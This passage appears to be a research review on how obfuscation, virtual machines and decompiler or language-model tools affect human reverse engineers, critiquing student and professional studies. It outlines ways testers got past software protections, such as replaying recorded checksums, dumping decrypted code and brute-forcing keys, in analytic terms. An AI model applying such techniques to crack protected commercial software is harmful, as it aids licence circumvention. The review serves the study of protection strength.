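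Language models show a similar inconsistency. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports how well a small model predicted the output of obfuscated functions. On HumanEval-X, renaming cut its accuracy from 76% to 40%, while flattening cut it only to 73%. On CruxEval-X, flattening had the larger effect, cutting accuracy from 83% to 68%, while renaming cut it to 75%. A ranking of protections based on one set of short functions may not hold for another, even with the same model.

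### Whether familiar names cause careless mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues explain the Python results with a psychological theory that distinguishes quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Readers are tempted to guess what a function does from familiar names. Meaningless names make guessing harder, so readers trace the code step by step and make fewer mistakes.

In one Python question with the original names, participants found the right words, "Hi my name is John", but missed that the function returns them as a list. Participants did better when the researchers renamed `letter` to `var_bc5a`, which may have made them check what the code did with the variable.

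The response times fit less well with the idea that familiar names lead to careless guesses. When the researchers sorted answers into five groups by speed, the two fastest groups got 75% to 78% right on the original Python code, where quick answers should often have been wrong. Overall accuracy on this code was only 37.5%, so the slower readers must have done much worse. On renamed Python, where careful tracing should have helped, accuracy fell from 78% among the fastest answers to 30% among slower ones.

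The theory also has trouble with JavaScript. Familiar names should invite careless guesses there too, yet removing them halved accuracy.

In some of the other versions, the fastest answers were less likely to be correct. In Python with altered control flow, 20% of the fastest answers were correct, compared with 64% in the second-slowest group and 33% in the slowest. With misleading names, correct answers typically took longer than wrong ones in both languages, as one would expect if quick readers believed the names.

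None of these comparisons cleanly tests whether hasty guesses cause the mistakes, because participants chose how long to spend. People answer an easy function quickly and correctly whatever its names are, but may spend minutes on a difficult one and still get it wrong. A better experiment would make some participants study the original code for a minimum time before answering. If hasty guesses are the cause, those participants should do about as well as people with renamed code.

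### Names that mislead

An earlier experiment provides some independent support for the idea that original names can do harm. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from widely used libraries. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. Others first saw single letters instead, and the researchers revealed the names in stages.

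The original names saved a lot of time in three methods. In one of the three, developers who had the original names understood the code in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who started with letters instead took 12.5 to 22 minutes.

In two other methods, only people who had the original names from the start made mistakes. One of these methods replaces individual characters in a text, each with its own substitute. Its parameters are called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and two of the four developers who saw these names from the start thought it replaced one phrase with another. Everyone who started with letters in place of the names got it right. Working through the logic before seeing the names may have helped them, which is close to Nguyen's explanation.

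Avidan and Feitelson found misleading names without looking for them, so ordinary code probably contains many. The results of an experiment that compares "clear" and "renamed" code therefore also depend on how good the original names were.

Deliberately misleading names had no consistent effect in Nguyen's experiment. In both languages, accuracy with them was within five percentage points of accuracy with ordinary renaming. But the results differed by experience, according to figures Le and colleagues later published. Between original code and code with misleading names, accuracy fell from 34% to 26% among the least experienced participants and rose from 40% to 56% among the most experienced. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely more on a program's structure than on its names.

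That may be true, but the 56% seems to be only 15 correct answers out of 27, and "experienced" here means more than a year of using the language. Hänsch and colleagues found that obfuscation narrowed the gap between experienced and inexperienced programmers, but in Le's figures the gap between the most and least experienced groups was wider on all four obfuscated versions than on the original. The two studies used different tasks, and with so few answers per group the disagreement could easily be due to chance.

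An AI tool can also pass misleading names on to an analyst. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, on programs containing false names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes points apart. The model corrected such names in readable code. When simply asked to deobfuscate obfuscated code, it kept false names in all 13 runs, although its comments usually described the calculation correctly. Telling it to check the names against the mathematics didn't help, but asking it to write a fresh implementation removed most of the false names. The study covers only two small programs, and an analyst who reads the comments might notice the contradiction.

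### What predicting an output measures

Predicting an output has the advantage of a single correct answer. It also requires following a value through a few lines of code, which reverse engineers sometimes have to do. Votipka's participant did this when checking whether every path through a function wrote to a variable.

But people can do it without understanding what the code is for. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, calls it interpretation, because a reader can execute the instructions one at a time as a computer would. Feitelson uses "comprehension" to mean understanding the purpose of the code well enough to explain the code, name it or predict its output once it is no longer visible.

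Conversely, a person who understands the code may still give the wrong output. In the question about the three-number sequence, participants had to give the result of `myFunct(14)`, which is 927. Working this out by hand takes a dozen steps of addition, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. Only one of the 12 answers on the original and misleading versions was correct. Most of the wrong answers were small numbers, so those participants had probably guessed instead of doing the sums. An analyst at work would run the function and get the number immediately.

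Participants also did not have to search for the relevant code, a task in which meaningful names had helped students in the Java experiments. Even if meaningless names make readers of short Python functions more careful, such names could still add hours to an attacker's work on a large program.

Participants also could not use a debugger, rename variables as they worked out their meaning, or stop once they knew enough for their purpose. The 140 seconds is therefore a human baseline for students tracing a short function by hand, and they got fewer than half the answers right. An AI system that can run code would easily beat that time, but mostly because of its tools.

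Le and colleagues gave the same questions to seven small language models, which, like the students, had to predict the outputs by reading the code. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with seven billion parameters, got 64% right on the original code and 56% with both protections, compared with 40% and 31% for the students. Its lowest score was 52%, on code with misleading names. The four models trained to reason step by step tended to fail on the same questions as the students, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. The other three showed almost no correlation with the students, so questions that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a model.

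## Professionals against protected programs, and students as their stand-ins

ASPIRE, a software protection project funded by the European Union, came closer to commercial conditions than the student experiments described so far. Professional penetration testers, who attack products so that their makers can fix weaknesses, worked full-time for 30 days on three protected programs. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) analyses the testers' reports. *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2019) adds the results of a public challenge with cash prizes.

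Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ASPIRE, found no other experiment in their review that gave professional testers enough time to use their full skills against compiled, protected software and also documented their methods.

### Three programs and a month to attack them

Three security companies supplied the programs, which were Android apps with their sensitive parts in compiled libraries. The apps were mock-ups about as complex as commercial products, so the companies did not have to share their real source code with the other project partners.

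| Program | Company | Lines of source code | Kinds of protection | The testers' task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media player | Nagravision | 6,487 | 5 | Defeat the controls on who may play the content |
| Licence manager | SafeNet | 58,283 | 6 | Forge a valid licence key |
| One-time password system | Gemalto | 338,103 | 3 | Generate valid passwords without credentials |

Each company's security experts chose the combination of protections they thought would be most effective for their program. Besides obfuscation, the project's tools offered anti-debugging, which stops an analyst from attaching a debugger, and white-box cryptography, which blends a secret key into the code that uses it. The tools could also move code to a server, as in the Turin experiment with SpaceGame.

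The teams combined outside testers with the companies' own analysts. Each team attacked only its own company's program, so any difference between the three attacks could come from the program, the protections or the team. The study cannot show how much time the protections added, because no team worked on an unprotected version.

At the end of the month, each team delivered a written report. The researchers had asked for six things: the activities and the share of time each took, the expertise required, the obstacles, the decisions and changes of strategy, the work needed to repeat the attack on a large scale, and an economic estimate of the effort. The reports covered these points unevenly, and none gave the shares of time.

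### Turning the reports into a model

Seven researchers read the reports and independently attached short labels to relevant passages, although not all of them labelled all three reports. For example, a tester wrote that "static analysis with a tool such as IDA Pro is difficult at best" because the libraries were obfuscated, and one researcher labelled this as discarding a possible line of attack. (IDA Pro is a widely used disassembler.) In two conference calls, the group then reviewed all the labels and agreed on a set of general concepts, such as choosing the path of least resistance. They also recorded connections between the concepts, such as one activity causing another or being a condition for it.

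The professionals' reports received 459 labels, 279 of them on the media player report, which was the most detailed. The resulting model is therefore weighted towards one team's account. The number of labels is also a poor measure of how often the testers did something, because it depends on the labeller's habits. When four groups of researchers later labelled the same report from the public challenge, one group attached 129 labels and two others attached 33 each.

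### How the professionals got past protections

Like the experts in Votipka's interviews, the testers began by narrowing down the code they had to understand. They searched for text strings and watched the program's requests to the operating system, because some of these occur near the secret they wanted to find. They also got clues from familiar libraries, even when the main code was well protected.

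They then formed hypotheses about the protections. The media player team could not attach a debugger because another process was already debugging the program. Android allows only one debugger per process, so a program can block others by attaching its own. The testers guessed that this was deliberate and studied the trick on a simpler program with a similar protection.

Removing a protection completely was usually difficult and expensive, so the testers often looked for a way around it. Ceccato and colleagues give several examples from the reports:

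- Where a program decrypted its own code before running it, testers could collect the decrypted code at that moment instead of breaking the encryption.
- The password team interfered with the system calls behind the anti-debugging protection, using an emulator and a modified operating system kernel.
- The licence manager team wrote a small program that loaded a protected library and ran it in isolation, where they controlled everything around it.

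The licence manager team also removed opaque predicates by combining observations of the running program with symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and calculates which conditions can ever be true. None of the student experiments in Trento, Turin or Sannio required anything like this. A student who had never used symbolic execution could easily have spent hours reading fake code that the professionals' tools would have identified.

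Testers also lost time to Android's restrictions on network access and file size and to the limitations of their own tools. Some of the 30 days therefore went on problems they would have faced without any obfuscation.

Throughout the work, the testers estimated how much effort each possible attack would take and often dropped those that seemed like too much work. Ceccato and colleagues conclude that how hard a protection looks to break matters even more than its theoretical strength, and that weak protections such as renaming are worth using because they may put attackers off the quickest route. This is plausible but untested, since no team attacked the same program with and without renaming. The researchers list the link between apparent strength and actual delay as a subject for future experiments.

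If attackers choose their route this way, the time needed to undo a protection can greatly overstate the delay it causes. Suppose undoing an obfuscation takes 40 hours, but running the protected library in isolation takes six. A test that forbids the second method would measure a delay of 40 hours, when a professional would be delayed by only six.

### Eight public challenges and one winner

For the public challenge, the project put eight small command-line programs online. Each program checked whether the user had typed the right key, a random string of 64 characters. Every copy had a different key, so participants could not share answers. The first person to break each program could claim €200, but had to reveal their identity to the organisers and answer questions by email about how they did it.

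The programs had between 78 and 209 lines of source code. Their protected binaries contained between 12 kilobytes and 5 megabytes of code, because the tools mixed their own code with the program's. All eight programs used opaque predicates, flattening and code guards, which detect changes by calculating a checksum of the program's code. Each program also had its own protections.

| Challenge | Main additional protections | Result |
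|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anti-debugging, and code downloaded from a server | Unbroken |
| 2 | Key stored as encoded numbers | Third to fall |
| 3 | Encoded numbers and anti-debugging | Fourth to fall |
| 4 | Custom virtual machine | Fifth to fall |
| 5 | White-box cryptography and anti-debugging | First to fall |
| 6 | Delays of about 11 days per character, with a server that checks for tampering | Unbroken |
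| 7 | Convoluted control flow and anti-debugging | Second to fall |
| 8 | Key checked by a server, one character at a time | Unbroken |

The same person, an experienced amateur, broke all five. To get past the code guards, the winner ran an unmodified copy of the program, used a debugger to note the correct checksums, and supplied those values when a modified copy needed them. Brute force worked against one of the cryptographic protections because the program processed each 16-byte block independently.

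ASPIRE had reused a publicly available interpreter for its custom virtual machine, which should otherwise have forced the winner to learn an unfamiliar language. The winner compared the interpreter's source code with the decompiled challenge to find differences, which must have saved a lot of work. The result shows the danger of building a protection from public parts, but it is weak evidence about virtual machines designed from scratch.

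The three unbroken programs all relied on a server, which fits the finding in Turin that moving code to a server reduced students' success. But a challenge can also remain unbroken because few people try it or because it is awkward to set up. The winner reported trouble with a networking library and suspected their own device was the cause. Challenge 8 remained unbroken even though it seems to have had a serious weakness. The program checked each character of the key with the server only if the previous one was correct, so an attacker who watched the network traffic should have been able to guess the key one character at a time. With 62 possible letters and digits for each of the 64 characters, that takes at most 62 × 64 = 3,968 guesses.

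The winner also learned from each challenge and reused methods that had worked before, so the order in which the programs were broken does not rank the protections by strength.

### What the amateur did differently

The researchers ended up with 169 concepts, of which 76 appeared only in the professionals' reports, 23 only in the amateur's, and 70 in both. Three quarters of the concepts needed to describe the amateur's work (70 of 93) had therefore already come up in the professionals' reports. Both the professionals and the amateur used debuggers, looked for the path of least resistance and changed data while the program was paused.

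Only the professionals used symbolic execution and several other advanced kinds of analysis. They also put more effort into preparing tools and making their attacks repeatable, whereas the amateur did more by hand. Ceccato and colleagues warn against generalizing these differences to all professionals and amateurs. The professionals' programs were between 31 and 1,600 times as long as the longest challenge, and the professionals had to write detailed reports, while the amateur only had to be first.

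Program size alone could explain much of the difference in automation. Suppose a protection appears in many places, and an analyst can either remove it by hand in ten minutes per place or spend 16 hours writing a script that removes it everywhere. Working by hand is faster for 20 places, where it takes a little over three hours, but much slower for 1,000, where it takes 167 hours. Multiplying the time from a short experiment by the size of a commercial program would therefore badly overestimate how long a professional needs.

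### Why the study produced so few times

The companies let their testers take part only under strict conditions, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The researchers had to interfere as little as possible with the testers' work. They could not record video or capture the screens, and they had to accept free-form reports instead of structured questionnaires. The reports, the testers' names and the number of testers on each team remained confidential. The companies could also veto the publication of sensitive details, and the 2019 paper marks 11 such gaps with the word "omissis" ("omitted").

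The testers worked on the programs for 30 days, but this doesn't show how long any attack took. Their total effort is also unknown, because the size of each team is secret. If a month contains 21 eight-hour working days, a team of two would work 336 hours and a team of six would work 1,008.

The public challenge has a similar problem, because its website recorded when participants submitted their solutions, which doesn't show how many hours they worked. The researchers asked the winner to estimate the time spent on each challenge, but their analysis covers the winner's methods and obstacles instead.

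According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies' managers feared that information about their experts' skills and favourite methods would help their adversaries. Individual reverse engineers can have similar reasons for secrecy. Zhang's group launched the Grand Reverse Engineering Challenge, which offered $10,000 in prizes to people who installed software that recorded how they worked. One Reddit commenter objected that taking part would mean selling their techniques to Denuvo, a vendor of protection tools. A single comment can't show how widespread this attitude is, but the objection makes sense, because a vendor that knows how someone breaks its product can block that method.

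Professionals do sometimes allow observation. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, five of the nine experiments listed as having no student participants used screen recording, live observation or similar methods, but none of those five involved legitimate software with obfuscation or other protections. Professionals therefore seem most reluctant to be observed doing the work that obfuscation researchers want to time. This reluctance could also bias any study that does record such work, because the people with the most valuable methods have the most to lose by showing them.

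### A timed study of virtual machines

A newer study, *ShieldedCode* (Mo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), gives times for people attacking heavily protected code. It presents a language model that translates ordinary functions into code for a custom virtual machine. Twelve graduate students in computer security tested the protection by analysing 20 functions protected by virtual machines, and three professional reverse engineers took part "for validation". Participants had to work out each function's algorithm and write equivalent pseudocode, an informal version of the program. The comparison included two commercial protection tools, VMProtect and Themida.

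| Protection | Mean time when successful | Success rate | Time relative to unprotected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| VMProtect 3.7 | 3.4 hours | 67% | 17 |
| Themida 3.1 | 3.9 hours | 58% | 19 |
| ShieldedCode | 14.7 hours | 17% | 72 |

The last column is calculated from the published times. These increases are far larger than any average delay in the student experiments on Java and C. A custom virtual machine plausibly slows people much more than renaming does, but the exact figures are hard to trust.

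The main problem is that Mo and colleagues report a fixed limit of 30 to 45 minutes per function, so nobody could have succeeded on one after 3.4 hours. The long times can't be totals for all 20 functions either, unless people needed only 37 seconds for each unprotected one.

The times also cover only successful attempts. For ShieldedCode, that leaves out 83% of attempts, so the true delay could be longer than the table shows. The three success rates below 100% match 8, 7 and 2 successes out of 12. If each of the 12 students made one attempt per protection, ShieldedCode's 14.7 hours would be the average of two people.

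Mo and colleagues developed the protection and ran the study themselves, which gave them a stake in the result. They acknowledge that the scores of some competing models are estimates based on their design. Their model also produced working code on the first attempt for only 27% of functions at the lowest protection level and 15% at the highest. A function that doesn't work would be hard to reverse engineer for reasons unrelated to protection, so a repeat of the study should first confirm that participants receive working code. It should also report the students' and professionals' results separately. Until then, the table supports the idea that virtual machines cause long delays, but it can't serve as a human baseline.

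### The case for using students

Zhang and colleagues tabulate 31 distinct studies, 13 of which used bachelor's or master's students. At least ten of those 13 recruited the students at the researchers' own institutions. None of the 13 papers argues that students are a better choice than professionals, and most don't discuss the disadvantages of using students.

Researchers who defend using students mostly say they had no alternative. Ceccato's group called students "the only pragmatic possibility" for their Java experiments. The group tried to limit the problem by including students with different levels of experience and looking at the fastest attacks. They also suggested that many hackers are much like the best students, but offered no supporting data.

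Viticchié's group in Turin argued that if everyone in an experiment has similar skills, comparing clear and protected code should be as valid with students as with professionals, even though professionals would be faster on both versions. Research on ordinary software engineering gives this some support, since a change in working methods can affect both groups similarly even when their absolute results differ.

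Students can stand in for professionals only if a protection slows both groups by about the same factor. Suppose a student needs 60 minutes for a task with clear code and 120 with protected code, because working through the protection takes an hour. A professional who needs 20 minutes for the clear version would need 40 for the protected one if the slowdown were the same. But a professional with a script that removes the protection in five minutes would need 25, an increase of only a quarter.

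The ASPIRE reports suggest that protections can delay experienced attackers less, because these attackers recognised protections they had seen before and reused their earlier methods. The results of Hänsch and colleagues imply that the effect can also be larger for experienced people. The student experiments may therefore exaggerate the delay for professionals with some protections and understate it with others.

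Direct comparisons could settle this, but only four of the 13 student studies also included more experienced reverse engineers. Yakdan and colleagues (2016) tested decompilers on malware with 21 students and nine professionals, and found that the professionals did better overall. This result does not show whether a protection slows both groups equally. Just one of the four studies used protected versions of legitimate software, and it offers only speculation about how students and professionals might differ.

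Another argument is that final-year software engineering students have skills close to those of newly hired programmers. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this applies to reverse engineering, because most computer science graduates have had little training in it. They do see a case for using students when the alternative is a handful of professionals, since a larger group gives a more reliable average. However, that average estimates how students perform, and professionals may perform differently.

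### What researchers remove to make tasks possible

Most researchers have simplified the tasks in their experiments to suit students. In seven of the nine student experiments on obfuscated programs, participants received source code instead of a binary. Source code, short sessions and small programs all reduce the need for skills that students lack, such as reading machine code, planning a long attack or adapting tools. This makes students more comparable with professionals on these tasks, but it also makes the tasks less like professionals' real work.

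Reading decompiled code is a good example of what disappears. Zhang and colleagues show how a decompiler can change a simple line after the compiler has optimised it:

```
state = (value == 0 ? 9 : 4);                    // source code
state = (ulong)(-(uint)(value == 0) & 5) + 4;    // decompiled
```

Both lines set `state` to 9 if `value` is zero and to 4 otherwise. In the decompiled version, if the comparison produces 1, the minus sign turns it into a number whose binary digits are all ones, so `& 5` gives 5, and adding 4 gives 9. If the comparison produces 0, only the 4 remains. Flattened code contains many such lines because the program has to keep selecting the next block. Experienced reverse engineers recognise the pattern, while most students have to work it out. An experiment that gives participants source code removes this delay, even for people it would have slowed considerably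 in practice.

Professionals also know that decompilers produce errors, and they correct the output when it looks wrong, while students are more likely to trust it. The experiments on decompiled Java avoided this problem because their obfuscations left the decompiled code accurate.

### Four years of experiments in one course

Zhang and colleagues instead studied students in a master's course on software hacking and protection at Ghent University. They trained the students for most of a semester, then gave them compiled programs with advanced protections and the same kinds of tools professionals use. To keep the work manageable, they asked for only one or two steps of an attack. For example, students might have to identify which checks in a licence checker were real and which were decoys, but not crack it.

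In several experiments, the researchers also labelled relevant parts of the program for participants in advance, as an expert would have done by that stage. They sometimes prohibited shortcuts such as brute force, because a commercial product would have other protections to block them. These restrictions make it easier to isolate one protection's effect, but the results then apply only to attackers who follow the permitted route.

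From 2022 onwards, students worked in two rounds a week apart. The researchers used the first round to assess the students' skill, then spread stronger and weaker students evenly across the versions in the second. Few earlier experiments had balanced their groups this way.

| Year | Students who registered | Programs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 of 54 | Two licence-key checkers with opaque predicates | Too few participants, and the recording software slowed their machines |
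| 2022 | 36 of 52 | Licence checkers hidden inside large open-source programs | Too complex to finish in a lab session |
| 2023 | 30 of 30 | The two *RE-Mind* programs, then a simpler licence checker in a large program | Reading patterns similar to *RE-Mind*, but too few finished the second round |
| 2024 | 40 of 51 | Small programs with different combinations of protections | Differences in how students worked, with the full numerical comparison left for later |

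Recruitment worked well after the first year. Students took part voluntarily and under pseudonyms, and did the same lab assignment as everyone else. They received gift cards worth €50, or €100 in 2023, when everyone registered.

Measuring the protections was much harder. After four years, Zhang and colleagues do not report how much any of their protections slowed the students. They found only a narrow range between challenges that were too easy and challenges that hardly anyone could solve. Outside that range, delay is hard to measure because either everyone finishes quickly or nearly all the times are censored.

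Small technical details could push a task out of that range. In the second round in 2023, the source code contained ten licence checks, but the compiler copied some of them into several places, so the students faced 38. In 2024, the researchers tested candidate programs on PhD students and postdocs from their own group, who coped well with code that manipulates individual bits, but the master's students found it far harder. Several people in the research group did not work on reverse engineering, so general experience with low-level software apparently made a large difference.

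A clearer result came from the replication of *RE-Mind*, in which the Ghent students used Ghidra, a full disassembler and decompiler, instead of the original blurred display. Their reading patterns were broadly similar to those in the original study, but they differed in how far they followed a definite direction or explored. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Ghidra's search and cross-reference functions. The Ghent programs also kept their function names, which may have helped students decide where to go.

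The group also partly solved the problem of recording people at work, with software that took regular screenshots and logged keystrokes and mouse clicks in whichever tools the students used. Labelling the recordings by hand took longer than the recordings themselves, so the researchers built a second program that recognises which function is on the screen and what the user does there. In one published extract, a Ghidra user opens a function, labels an address, follows a reference to another function and names a variable "license key" in less than three minutes. Researchers could use logs like this to measure how long people spend finding the relevant code and how long they spend understanding it, which was not possible in the earlier studies of professionals.

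Zhang and colleagues don't recommend their approach for studying the best attack strategies or many layers of protection, because both require more time and planning than a student lab allows. They also worry that grading the labs weakened students' intrinsic motivation to take part. The university stopped grading them in the 2025–26 academic year, and the group plans to resume its experiments the following year with volunteers in ungraded training sessions.

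## Language-model help for novice and expert analysts

The gap between beginners and professionals depends partly on their tools. An experienced analyst can recognise a loop in awkward decompiled code, or guess what an unnamed variable holds. A tool that does this should help beginners most, because experts can already do it. Two experiments tested this idea with better decompiler output, and a third tested it with language models.

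### A more readable decompiler

Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware*, compared three decompilers. Hex-Rays was the leading commercial product, DREAM was the researchers' own, and DREAM++ was a version of DREAM that they had changed to produce code more like a programmer's. These lines show the kind of change they wanted:

```
v1 = 0; v2 = 1;                                       // typical decompiled code
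if (a1 > 0) do { v2 = v2 * foo(v1); v1 = v1 + 1; } while (v1 < a1);

result = 1;                                           // the same code, tidied up
for (i = 0; i < max; i++) result = result * foo(i);
```

DREAM++ also recognises some common routines. For example, it replaces a loop that counts the characters in a text with a call to the library function `strlen`. It does all this with hand-written rules, not a language model.

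The participants were 21 students who had taken a malware course and nine professional malware analysts. They answered questions about six functions from real malware, including one that decrypts part of the Stuxnet worm. A score above 70% counted as a pass. Three outside analysts supplied the functions, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their own decompiler. Each participant analysed two functions with each decompiler, without knowing which one had produced the code. *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation* (Yakdan, 2018) gives the full results.

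| Decompiler | Students' mean score | Students' passes | Professionals' mean score | Professionals' passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 38% | 11 of 42 | 61% | 9 of 18 |
| DREAM | 51% | 16 of 42 | 79% | 15 of 18 |
| DREAM++ | 70% | 30 of 42 | 85% | 15 of 18 |

With DREAM++, the gap between students and professionals shrank from 24 percentage points to 14, and students with DREAM++ scored higher than professionals with Hex-Rays. The students' improvement was highly significant. The professionals gained 23 points over Hex-Rays, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), possibly because there were only nine of them.

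The researchers graded the answers themselves and could tell which decompiler each person had used, because the answers quoted variable names. Too few people succeeded with the other two decompilers to compare times properly. On three of the six functions, only one student passed with Hex-Rays.

### Names recovered by machine learning

In the second experiment, reported in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested DIRTY, a machine-learning model trained on a large collection of programs to predict the names and types of variables in decompiled code. The 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person. Each answered two questions about each of four short open-source functions. For each function, each participant was randomly assigned to see either plain Hex-Rays output or the same code with DIRTY's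 names and types.

DIRTY made no significant difference to correctness or time. In the study's statistical model, it lowered the odds of a correct answer by 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% lower to 45% higher. It added 26 seconds per question, with an interval from 7 seconds saved to 59 seconds lost. These results rule out a dramatic benefit, but not a moderate one.

On one question, the names clearly did harm. The function visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each one. Participants had to say which argument was the tree, which was the function to call and which was extra data. The important line looked like this:

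```
v5 = a2(a3, a1);        // Hex-Rays
ret = (e)(cmp, t);      // DIRTY
```

In both versions, the name before the parentheses is the function being called, so the function is `a2` in the plain code and `e` in DIRTY's version, and the extra data is `a3` and `cmp`. But `cmp` is a common name for a comparison function, and DIRTY had also given it a comparison function's type. Nearly everyone with the plain code answered correctly, while almost half of those with DIRTY's names answered incorrectly. Participants who answered correctly said they had checked how the code used each variable. Those who answered incorrectly had mostly trusted the names.

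Participants still preferred DIRTY's variable names to the plain ones, so an analyst's liking for a tool is poor evidence that it helps.

Developers usually evaluate tools like DIRTY by measuring how closely the recovered names match the originals. Yang and colleagues found that these scores did not reliably track people's performance. Higher Jaccard similarity, which counts shared sequences of letters, was associated with longer times and fewer correct answers. A higher BERTScore, which compares meanings, was associated with more correct answers. BLEU, another measure of overlap, had no significant relationship with correctness.

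These correlations don't show that more accurate names slow people down, because each measure has only four values, one per function, and the functions also differ in difficulty. The correlations also reflect performance with DIRTY's names, not the improvement over plain code. Still, developers can't assume that a tool with a good similarity score will help analysts.

### Two programs, one with a language model

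In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues tested language models inside a decompiler. They first surveyed 153 people who had used such models for reverse engineering. Of these, 36 said the models were useful, 104 said they were sometimes useful, and 13 said they were not useful. The most common request was for a summary of a function, which 100 people reported making. Respondents said that models explained decompiled code and well-known algorithms well, but did worse on large, obfuscated or highly mathematical code.

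The researchers used the answers to choose six features for an add-on to the IDA Pro disassembler. Participants could right-click a function to ask the model to summarise it, identify a known algorithm, suggest a name for the function or its variables, look for vulnerabilities, or explain a library call. They could ask other questions in a chat window.

Forty-eight of the survey's respondents completed the experiment. Half called themselves experts and averaged six years' experience, while the other half called themselves novices and averaged two. The grouping did not depend on the experiment's results, unlike in the *RE-Mind* study, which divided people by how fast they finished.

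The researchers wrote two programs for the experiment, each with 26 functions and 400 to 500 lines of source code. Participants received only the compiled versions and had to explain how an attacker could read a secret file in each.

- The first program is a server that accepts encrypted commands. An attacker has to find the administrator's name and password in the code, notice that the encryption key depends on the clock and can therefore be guessed, and then send the right sequence of commands.
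- The second program stores encrypted files. An attacker can trick its `show` command into revealing a fingerprint of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities until one matches the fingerprint.

Each participant had access to the language model for one randomly chosen program and worked on the other without it. The order of the programs was also random. Participants decided when to stop and write up their solution.

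The programs needed to be equally difficult, and their complexity metrics were almost the same, but the evidence from participants is less clear. According to the paper's text, 87% of participants agreed that the difficulty was similar, but its table of answers shows 31 of 48, or 65%. Scores without the model did not differ significantly between the programs, but across all sessions, experts and novices both scored more than a point higher on the server. If the programs were equally hard without the model, the model must have raised scores more on the server than on the file store.

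### The understanding rate

Two researchers graded each write-up from 0 to 8. There was one point for each of seven facts about the program and an eighth for a fully correct solution. One fact about the server, for example, was that its key depends on the clock. The graders awarded exactly the same points to 82 of the 96 write-ups. The study then divided the score by the time taken:

understanding rate = score / minutes

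This rate resembles the correct tasks per minute used in the obfuscation experiments, but it includes credit for partial understanding. Someone who earns 4 points in 80 minutes has a rate of 0.05 points per minute.

The rate can favour people who stop early. An analyst who produces a perfect write-up after an hour gets 8/60, or 0.13 points per minute, while one who notices two easy facts and gives up after ten minutes gets 0.20. Averaging these rates also gives a lot of weight to the fastest sessions, as in the experiment on merged variables.

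The scoring also suited the language model. Three of the server's seven facts were the names of standard algorithms, as were two of the file store's. A participant with the model could learn these names with a few clicks. Basque and colleagues showed an example in their conference talk, a decompiled function from the server. Its loop repeats steps like these, condensed here and with shorter variable names:

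```
q -= ((p << 4 ^ p >> 5) + p) ^ (k[s >> 11 & 3] + s);
s += 1640531527;
```

The model summarised the function as decrypting one 64-bit block with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. An expert might recognise the large constant, but a novice could spend a long time on these lines. The code is actually XTEA, a later version that mixes in the key differently. The answer still earned the point because the grading also used the name TEA, but an analyst who relied on the summary to write a decryption program would get incorrect output.

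### Novices improved, and experts did not clearly change

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it. Basque and colleagues report a 98.55% increase, which is consistent with these rounded averages. The difference was significant (p = 0.03). The published effect size of 0.38 means that a randomly chosen novice session with the model would have a higher rate than one without it about 69% of the time.

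Experts' rates did not change significantly. The paper describes their average gain as marginal, without giving a figure. Novices using the model did not differ significantly from experts, whether or not the experts used it. The researchers conclude that the model brought novices up to expert level.

One of the paper's figures seems to contradict this result. To check that the self-described experts were more skilled, the researchers compared the two groups without the model, but there they give the novices' average rate as 0.06 instead of 0.04. The 0.06 is probably an average of all sessions, with and without the model, since the midpoint between 0.04 and 0.07 is 0.055. The scores in the same passage, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, also match the averages for all sessions in the paper's summary table. The true gap between the groups without the model would then be larger than reported.

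The claim that novices reached expert level needs more caution, because some novices evidently did as well as the best experts while others remained far behind. The researchers also compared the ten people with the highest understanding rates in their sessions with the model and the ten with the lowest. The top ten included five novices and five experts, but nine of the bottom ten were novices. If both groups had performed equally well with the model, the bottom ten would include nine or more novices only about once in 200 times.

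A doubled rate can reflect higher scores as well as shorter times, so it doesn't mean that novices needed half as long. A novice could go from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute by earning 3.5 points in 50 minutes instead of 3 in 75, or by still working for 75 minutes and earning just over 5 points. The paper gives average scores and times for all sessions together, not with and without the model, so we can't tell which happened more often.

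On average, experts worked for about 67 minutes per program and scored 4.8 out of 8, while novices worked for about 70 minutes and scored 3.1. With average scores this low, few people can have understood everything, so the times are useful baselines for partial understanding but not for solving the programs.

*ALT4Decompile* (2025) offers weaker evidence that beginners benefit more. In its user study, 12 people rated a decompiler based on a language model. The paper reports that the least experienced group benefited most and that the professionals gave lower ratings. But these were opinions, and Yang's study showed that people can like a tool that doesn't measurably help them.

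### What 24 experts can show

A benefit for experts could easily have gone unnoticed in a study of this size. The smallest difference that a comparison of two equal groups will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

Here n is the number of people in each group. With 24 sessions on each side, the result is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Suppose experts average 0.08 points per minute with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation is invented, but individual rates did vary widely. The top ten sessions with the model averaged 0.17 and the bottom ten 0.02. Under these assumptions, the model would have to raise the experts' rate by 0.04, or 50%, for the study to detect the improvement reliably. The study would detect a 25% improvement little more than a quarter of the time.

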